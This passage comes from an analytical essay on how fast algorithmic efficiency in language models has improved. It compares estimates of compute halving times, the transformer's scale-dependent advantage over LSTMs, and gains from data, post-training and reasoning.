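The transformer soon replaced older designs, so its advantage over them is one measure of the new methods that Yudkowsky thought a halving time would miss. Ho and colleagues modeled this advantage as a fixed percentage reduction in loss, compared with other networks with the same effective parameters and data. The best fit was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, an older network would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). After the data review, the estimate was 9.6 times.

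This 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of average progress at the 8.4-month halving time for methods, or about a fifth of all the progress since 2014, counted in halvings. Training compute was also doubling about every six months at the time, so the formula for the wait implies that the gain brings the crossing date forward by about ten months. If that is typical of a major new design, breakthroughs shouldn't change a compute-based forecast much.

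But the estimate would probably look modest even if the transformer had helped large models far more, because it assumes that older networks would have kept improving with scale almost as well as transformers do. Hernandez and Brown had found a larger gain on one translation test, where a transformer matched a 2014 network with 61 times less compute. Ho and colleagues also pointed out that the transformer may have made it worthwhile to spend more on training, in which case some of the progress attributed to compute in the equation should be attributed to the transformer.

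Their estimate for another advance fell sharply between the first and final versions of their paper. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers behind the scaling law showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's summary of the first version, put the gain from correcting this at 8 to 16 months of progress. The final paper put the compute saving at only 1.25-fold to 1.6-fold, or two to five months of progress at a 7.5-month halving time.

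### Dividing the credit between scale and methods

Ho and colleagues extended their fitted trend from 2014 to 2023 and found that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold. In orders of magnitude, actual compute accounts for 58% of that growth and better methods for 42%.

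The 22,000-fold figure is best read as many smaller gains multiplied together. Nobody has observed 2014 methods matching a 2023 model with 22,000 times the compute, which is the kind of claim that Yudkowsky found absurd. Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warned that many improvements work only at certain scales.

They also compared pairs of models using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They replaced the older model's size, data and methods with the newer model's, one at a time. Because the effect of each switch depends on what has already changed, they averaged the results over every possible order. Scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and better methods for 5% to 40%. In the paper's final version, methods account for 24% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer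 to GPT-3. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu had found that methods accounted for 25% to 70%.

These results support Shulman's emphasis on compute, but they don't mean that methods improved slowly. The share due to methods falls whenever developers increase their spending faster, even if methods keep improving at the same rate, so a forecaster needs the halving time rather than this share.

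### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

The final paper repeats the main calculation under different assumptions. The halving times below are medians.

| Version of the analysis | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Adjusts for the size of each test's vocabulary | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
| Allows some loss to be irreducible | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
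| Allows for similarities between models from one paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |
| Counts repeated training on the same text, with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) |
| Counts repeated training on the same text in full | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) |

Most of the changes make little difference compared with the width of the intervals. The main exception is the definition of training data. Some developers trained a model on the same text hundreds of times, and the halving time falls by half if each pass counts as new data. When Ho and colleagues also assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't report the number of passes, the median fell to 1.7 months and the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from no progress. They had good reasons to prefer the size of the dataset, since repeating a text helps less each time.

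The small number of tests is another weakness. Researchers usually report results on them as perplexity (e^L), which a year of algorithmic progress lowered by about 10%. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data lowered its perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. At the fitted rate of progress, a drop that large would take nearly four years. Ho and colleagues expected such differences in training data to act mostly as noise or as one-time shifts, but any that built up gradually between 2012 and 2023 would look like progress in methods.

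The equation also can't separate better algorithms from better data. Forecasters can partly ignore this distinction, because either one lowers the compute required. But training on text that resembles Wikipedia may reduce the compute needed to do well on a Wikipedia test much more than the compute needed for AGI.

### When compute and the calendar rise together

The most serious statistical problem is that newer models are usually also bigger. Developers tended to introduce better methods and larger budgets together, so it is hard to estimate how much of the newer models' advantage comes from size and how much from the year. If the equation underestimates the effect of size, it overestimates the effect of the year.

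Ho and colleagues' equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In practice, some have better methods, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this could make their estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

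If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted effect of data includes some of the effect of their methods. The rate of progress is estimated as the effect of the year divided by the effect of data, so the estimate is too low. If better methods let developers win with less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in a case where better methods went with more data, and 93% in a case where they went with less.

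Whitfill thought some evidence suggested that the published estimate of the rate of progress was too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for data, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. Using the experimental value instead would make estimated progress about nine times slower and raise the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, longer than any that Cotra used.

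Such a large correction is probably wrong, and Whitfill called it only a first pass. The two exponents are not quite comparable, because the experiments measure how quickly data reduces the part of the loss above E, the irreducible loss, while Ho and colleagues' preferred version sets E to zero. Setting E to zero shrinks the measured effects of data and of the year in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio need not change much. Ho and colleagues doubted that setting E to zero explained the low exponent, because allowing for irreducible loss barely changed it. But that version estimated the irreducible loss on their largest test at zero, which is implausible for real text, so the check isn't very informative. They suspected instead that their models covered a range of compute in which high and low exponents are hard to distinguish.

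Records from a training contest also count against the ninefold correction. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same data and hardware, so bigger budgets can't be mistaken for better methods. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest records and reconstructions of the original GPT-2 to estimate progress from 2019 to 2026. With data held fixed, required compute fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, halving every 17 or 18 months. The contest records imply about a thirtyfold gain over those seven years, while Whitfill's correction implies only about a twofold gain.

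When Gundlach added a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, the factor rose to about 2.2 a year, or a halving every ten and a half months. This is slightly slower than Ho and colleagues' figure, but close given the uncertainty in both. Neither contest figure establishes the rate for large models. Some of the winning tricks work only on small networks or on this target, which inflates the estimate, and contestants can't change the model's size much, which may lower it. The allowance for data also relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

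### Where the figure stood in 2026

The original estimates remained in wide use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses both the 8.4-month halving time for language models and the nine-month halving time for image models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six each year. That range is close to Ho and colleagues' original interval, but much narrower than the one they published after reviewing their data.

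*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, notes that the eight-month figure agrees well with two others. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had guessed an improvement of about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of six months. A study of AI model prices had found about threefold a year, or seven and a half months. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but one of the three figures is an informed guess and another is based on the cost of using models, which can fall for different reasons than the cost of training them.

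Anson Ho, one of the 2024 paper's two lead authors, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and declined to defend threefold a year, or any other exact rate, for the initial training of language models, saying only that required compute falls "several times per year". Whitfill had also found an error in the 2024 paper's code, but fixing it changed the numbers very little.

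Ho's best guess was nonetheless higher than before. He put overall progress at about tenfold a year (a halving time of 3.6 months), with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold (12 months) and fiftyfold (about two months). The guess is higher partly because it includes improvements made after a model's initial training, which the 2024 study left out. He also drew on newer estimates that use scores on many tests of ability instead of text prediction, including about sixfold a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

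Cotra's fastest anchors improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, which is below Ho's entire 80% range. Her halving times were therefore very probably too long for the tasks that researchers can measure. The studies can't show whether her halving times were also too long for TAI. Cotra argued that researchers make faster progress on benchmarks they can work on directly, and this argument applies to text prediction too.

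The assumption that progress depends only on the date has held up worst. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. That leftover can include anything the equation omits. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, from experiments with retrained networks, that much of what looked like yearly progress came from a few inventions that save more compute in larger models. Ho and colleagues' results had weakly suggested this. When they let transformers improve with scale at a different rate from other networks, the equation predicted the missing results slightly better than their preferred version did.

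## Efficiency gains that depend on scale: the experiments of 2025

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained old and new language models to check whether better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is the assumption behind a single halving time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the inventions they tested saved little compute. The transformer accounts for most of the total gain, and it saves far more in large models than in small ones.

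The 2025 experiments were meant to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published results up to 2023. If methods had improved that much, it should be possible to identify the individual improvements and multiply their effects to reach that total.

### Small savings in small models

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach.

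| Modern component | What it does | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | Keeps the network's signals in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the signals within each layer | 1.17-fold |
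| Newer learning-rate schedules | Slow the learning down as training proceeds | Less than 1.05-fold |

The savings were smaller still in combination. Multiplying the separate results predicted that a transformer with four of its components reverted would need 3.4 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.3 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing parts one by one therefore exaggerates how much each has improved. This is a reason to distrust totals calculated by multiplying separate gains, including some of those below.

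Changing from a 2012-style network to a modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3. Estimates based on other researchers' results add factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60-fold, less than a 350th of the gain the experiments were meant to explain.

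### Why a saving can grow with compute

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at eight sizes, with up to 11 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers, and fitted a power law to the best results of each:

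L = E + A × C^(−γ).

L and E are the loss and the irreducible loss, as before, and C is training compute. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ sets its steepness. An old and a new method reach the same loss when

A_old × C_old^(−γ_old) = A_new × C_new^(−γ_new).

Solving for C_old and dividing by C_new gives the saving:

C_old / C_new = constant × C_new^(γ_new/γ_old − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the power on the right is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the saving keeps growing with scale as long as both power laws hold.

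The fitted exponents were about 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Since 0.093/0.067 − 1 is 0.39, the transformer's compute saving over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured saving was 6.3-fold for a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of about 8,000-fold, so an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^26 FLOP to match the transformer.

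The other inventions improved efficiency by about the same factor in large models as in small ones. The transformer with four reverted components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

### From 60-fold to 6,930-fold

Gundlach and colleagues put the frontier of training compute in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. According to their curves, switching from LSTMs to early transformers increases efficiency 725-fold at that scale. Training smaller models on more text, as developers learned to do in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else in the estimate contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 6,930-fold, roughly a third of Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data and many smaller inventions might account for the rest.

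The gain from the 2022 correction also depends on scale, though not through a simple change of exponent. The earlier recipe, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, put too much of each increase in compute into model size. This wasted little compute at the scales where they had tested it, but the waste grew as training runs got bigger. At the scale of the 2025 frontier, the correction reduced the compute required nearly tenfold. Counted in halvings of required compute, the correction and the switch to transformers together account for 89% of the efficiency gain up to 2023.

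The frontier here is a trend through many notable models, and the largest training runs were well above it. With the same exponents, the total for those runs would be higher.

The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 keeps the 6,930-fold total. A later revision lowers it to 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of six or seven unexplained.

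### How far to trust the extrapolation

The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for the size of that advantage. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had already found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in 2021, using speech models. But in the 2025 experiments, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM curve only from 10^16 FLOP upward, and according to Epoch AI, none of the LSTMs used as much as 10^17. They therefore extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from data that covered less than one.

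Small errors in the exponent have large effects over that distance. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the modern transformer's advantage at the 2023 frontier would be about 1,400-fold instead of 3,600-fold. The paper also reports a 26-fold saving at a loss of 4.4. That figure probably comes from the fitted curve too, rather than from a measurement, because an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach that loss.

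One outside estimate suggests that the curves diverge too quickly. At 10^19 FLOP, they imply a saving of more than 200-fold, but Jack Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20- to 50-fold at about that scale.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might narrow the gap or even change the exponents. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modernized LSTM reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same training compute. The two results are compatible, since Gundlach and colleagues studied the LSTMs of the 2010s. But the xLSTM result suggests that researchers might have found another way to get most of the gain without the transformer, though perhaps later, since the modernized LSTM appeared seven years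 after the transformer.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* complained that the experiments tested only six innovations, though the field had produced more than 40, many of them in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3. One of the paper's authors replied that those innovations came after the period they were trying to explain, which ended in mid-2023. The reply is fair, but it means the small savings in the ablations are poor evidence about progress since then.

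### Whether newer designs change the exponent

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether the transformer was the only invention to have changed the exponent. If it was, forecasters could treat it as a historical exception.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all share the same scaling exponents. In their theory, the exponents come from general features, such as how a model turns its outputs into probabilities and how its layers average out one another's errors, while changes to the design or data alter only the constants. The theory predicts that loss falls with compute to the power of one-sixth, or 0.167, and it fits published results from several families of models.

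The theory is meant for large, well-trained models, and Liu and Gore think exponents can be different early in training. This could be a problem for the LSTM comparison. The transformer exponent of 0.093 is well below one-sixth. Differences in data and in how the text was split may explain this, but it may also be that such small networks had not yet settled into their final rate of improvement. If so, their curves would be unreliable for predicting how models a million times larger improve.

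The best evidence against fixed exponents comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They started training a transformer with fewer layers and copied some of them partway through to make it deeper. They also rescaled the signals between blocks of layers and fed an early block's output back in. Together these changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. To test the trend, they trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest model used to fit it, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They estimated a 1.8-fold reduction in compute at that scale, but they didn't train a standard transformer that large and instead estimated its loss from the fitted curve.

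These experiments covered larger scales than the LSTM comparison, and the researchers tuned each design separately. When they reused the standard transformer's settings for one of the new designs, that design lost its better exponent. Undertuning the LSTM could similarly exaggerate the transformer's advantage in exponent.

But the change in exponent was small. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold saving at 10^25 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^31 FLOP, the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, the saving would be only about fivefold. Exponents can evidently change, but some changes matter less than the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

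Mixture-of-experts, Yudkowsky's example from 2021, may be a more important case. Versions of it are now common in leading models. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold saving, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. Forethought takes a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP from that work and a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP from another. For comparison, Cotra's fastest halving time would give less than a sixfold gain in five years.

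Theory gives this view less support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants, and Liu and Gore expect the same. There is more agreement about optimizers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that, in one comparison of optimizers, the better ones lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

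### A single invention that looks like a trend

An invention that saves more compute at larger scales can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then build bigger transformers until 2025 without any new ideas. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the models get bigger, Ho and colleagues' method would count a further tenfold gain from better algorithms.

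One commenter doubted that the method would make this mistake, because the data include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, the commenter argued, the equation should show no progress. That would be true with enough data, but model size and date are too closely correlated in this dataset. Anson Ho largely accepted the argument about scale, though he thought better data was also important and warned against relying too heavily on one paper.

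The measured rate therefore depends on which older method is used as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, a halving time of 17 months, but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

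A correction to Cotra's forecast should use the transformer as the reference. Transformers already existed in 2020, so her 2020 requirement already includes their advantage over LSTMs. Treating the later growth of that advantage as a fall in required compute would count it twice. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold over LSTMs by 2025, of which early transformers account for 846-fold. That leaves a 25-fold gain over early transformers in eight years, which means required compute halved about every 21 months.

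This is much slower than the eight-month halving time for language models and close to the 24 months that Cotra assumed for her fastest anchors. The estimate leaves out gains from better data and many recent inventions, so the true rate is probably faster. But forecasters can't simply replace her halving times with the eight-month figure, because some of the progress behind that figure came from an invention she had already accounted for.

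Progress was also slower for anyone who couldn't afford larger models. Forethought calculates from the same curves that methods improved only 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 for models trained with 10^18 FLOP, which means the compute required halved every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers. The paper estimates only 20-fold progress at this scale, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's own exponents, which imply a gain of about 90-fold from the transformer alone.

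### Support for both sides

The experiments support Shulman's argument that much of the progress in software follows from hardware, because developers get the full benefit of a scale-dependent method only if they can afford large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes a similar point about DeepSeek-V3, whose most valuable innovations work best at scale. The model's final training run needed less than a tenth as many chip-hours as that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

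Larger compute budgets also make good methods easier to find. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer's sixfold advantage might have been hard to distinguish from the effect of careful tuning. Forethought argues that in 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, because it would still be perhaps 100 times more efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. On this view, growing compute would eventually have revealed the transformer's advantage no matter who did the research.

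*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden, large improvement in algorithms would bring limited gains until the hardware caught up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that, in its own model, a change of exponent has the same effect as faster growth in compute spending. Forecasters who plot compute can include such gains without a separate trend for knowledge.

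The compute a transformer needs to reach a fixed target doesn't depend on how much compute its developers have, so buying more chips doesn't by itself lower the compute required for AGI. Shulman's argument needed a value for k, the number of times required compute halves for each doubling of available compute. The figure of 0.39 from the LSTM comparison isn't that value, because it describes transformers' growing advantage over a method nobody uses. Larger budgets reduce required compute only to the extent that they help researchers discover better methods, and the experiments didn't measure that.

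The results also strengthen Yudkowsky's objection. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for about three-quarters of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured in halvings of the compute required. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. The smooth trend in earlier studies may be due more to the steady growth of training runs than to a steady supply of ideas, so it is little help in predicting when the next change of architecture will come.

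A better exponent also matters most for the most distant targets. Suppose that a transformer could reach AGI with 10^31 FLOP. If both power laws held that far, which is well beyond any data, an LSTM would need about 10^38. A forecaster in 2016 who knew exactly how LSTMs scale would have overestimated the requirement by seven orders of magnitude. With available compute doubling every year, the predicted date would have been 23 years too late. Small experiments would have shown little of this difference even after the transformer appeared, because at 10^15 FLOP it reduced the compute needed only about sixfold.

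## Gains from data, post-training and inference, 2023 to 2026

The halving times covered so far are mostly based on how well a model predicts text after its main training run, called pretraining. Since 2023, developers have made much of their progress through better data, further training after pretraining, tools, and longer reasoning before a model answers. Estimates that include some of these gains suggest that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold to tenfold a year, compared with about threefold for text prediction. These estimates are very uncertain, and part of the fall comes from using resources elsewhere instead.

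### What happens to the cost

Post-training is any training developers do after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Inference is running the finished model.

| Source of the gain | Why an ability takes less training compute | Where costs rise |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | The model learns more useful things from each piece of text | Collecting, filtering and writing the data |
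| Distillation | A small model learns from a larger model's output | Training the larger model first |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A short extra run adds skills that pretraining teaches slowly | Expert examples, practice tasks and the extra run |
| Tools | The model can look up facts and use a calculator | Running the tools |
| Longer reasoning | A weaker model can work in steps or try many answers | Every use of the model |

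Unlike the other methods, longer reasoning takes extra compute each time somebody uses the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that a developer can cut inference compute tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute in training. The trade also works in reverse, within limits, so a model that reasons for longer can match one trained with far more compute.

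A forecaster can ignore this shift if the target is a single demonstration that a machine can do a task, which takes very little compute compared with the training run. But Cotra's target, transformative AI, has to change the world economy, which means running a great many copies. If each copy needs a lot of compute to run, a forecast based only on the training run will give too early a date.

### Compute-equivalent gain

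Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after pretraining. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP scores p on a test, and scores p* once developers add an enhancement. If the plain model would need C′ FLOP of training to score p*, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining.

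| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
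| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human examples and preferences) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they studied improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. They took their figures from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Often they could only find a larger model that the enhanced one had beaten, so their estimate in those cases is a lower bound on the gain.

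These gains can't be converted into a halving time, because each applies to particular tests and nobody knows how far they multiply when developers combine them. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is so large mainly because pretraining does little to help a model follow instructions. The ratio becomes very large whenever the older method barely improves with scale, as with old chess programs and modern opponents. Some of the gains also depend on scale, since step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones.

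By 2024 developers were training models to reason at length, not just prompting them to. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Its *AI software progress*, a running list of findings, describes this gain as being as large as the transformer's, at least on some benchmarks.

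Reinforcement learning of this kind depends on pretraining. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, explains that the method began to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks on their own, so there were successes to reward. This resembles the carry-over from short tasks to long ones that Cotra foresaw but left out of her model.

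### Estimates from many benchmarks at once

Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, capture gains that text prediction misses, but models usually outgrow a benchmark within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score = S(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. S is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

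They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share a training recipe and differ in compute, which avoids much of the confusion between the effects of size and date in the loss-based estimates. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, it halved about every four and a half months.

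The estimate of k rests on only four models per family, and small differences in it have large effects:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range runs from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

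The equation also counts any benefit from longer reasoning as a saving in training compute. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to reach that score using GPT-4.5's methods. It, however, used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, by doing more post-training on a smaller model. The saving in training was real, but some of the improvement requires extra compute whenever GPT-5 reasons at length, and the index leaves that compute out.

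Progress on the index has sped up. On a rescaled version, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Larger training runs don't seem to explain the speed-up, since Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says the speed-up may be limited to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during reinforcement learning.

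This supports Yudkowsky's view that a new method can disrupt a measured trend. But Ho and colleagues found that extending the index's trend in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have only slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

### Catching up is cheaper than going first

The fastest estimates come from measuring how little compute later developers need to match an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, identifies the models that set a new record for least training compute at each of a series of capability levels. It fits a line through the models at each level, and the slope gives the rate for that level. Different ways of averaging the slopes give a fall in required compute of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Ho reports the study's overall guess as 20-fold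 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Such lines often rest on a few models. Ho's extreme example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter argued that its estimate was too high because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data.

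Even a correct catch-up rate would overstate how fast the compute needed for the first AGI is falling, because later developers can learn from a better model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute spent on the larger model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for the second AGI, but the first developer can't use it this way because there is no earlier AGI to learn from.

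### The argument that most progress is in data

Millidge argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of what it covers is progress in data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a much better model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says that the two have nearly the same design, but that Qwen3's developers trained it on more text and chose that text to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. As a sign of how much developers spend on data, he also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training examples written by experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

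He offered little quantitative evidence and suggested settling the matter by training old and new designs on both old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports a test of this kind. The researchers paired model recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

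At the largest scale, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction by a factor of 44, but the newest recipe and data together reduced compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year. The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. The smaller combined reduction suggests that the gains overlap more than the 88% figure implies.

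The experiment gives good evidence that data matters more than model design for small models on these tests, but this may not hold for the largest models. Larger models have more capacity to spare for bad text, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train them on. The researchers also point out that many design improvements made larger training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up as a compute saving at small scale.

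Gundlach is skeptical for a different reason. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by repeating a small dataset many times, which wasted compute regardless of the text's quality. He suspects that better text improved efficiency only twofold to fourfold for a fixed amount of data, and that the rest of the apparent gain came from using data more sensibly. He finds the data argument more convincing for specialized benchmarks, where developers can supply training examples that closely resemble the test.

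This strengthens Cotra's case for assuming that progress toward a transformative model is slower than progress on benchmarks. Developers can buy data aimed at a known test, but nobody has a test for everything AGI must do. Millidge himself moved toward later dates for AGI because he thought a system that needed experts to cover every skill in such detail must lack some basic ability to learn. Ho, however, thinks tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more doubtful of fast progress, since models generalize to some extent.

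### Reproducing GPT-2

GPT-2 is a useful test case because programmers have repeatedly trained models to match it and published their methods. In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest version on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. By early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

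This is a fall in dollars, so it includes cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the total might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
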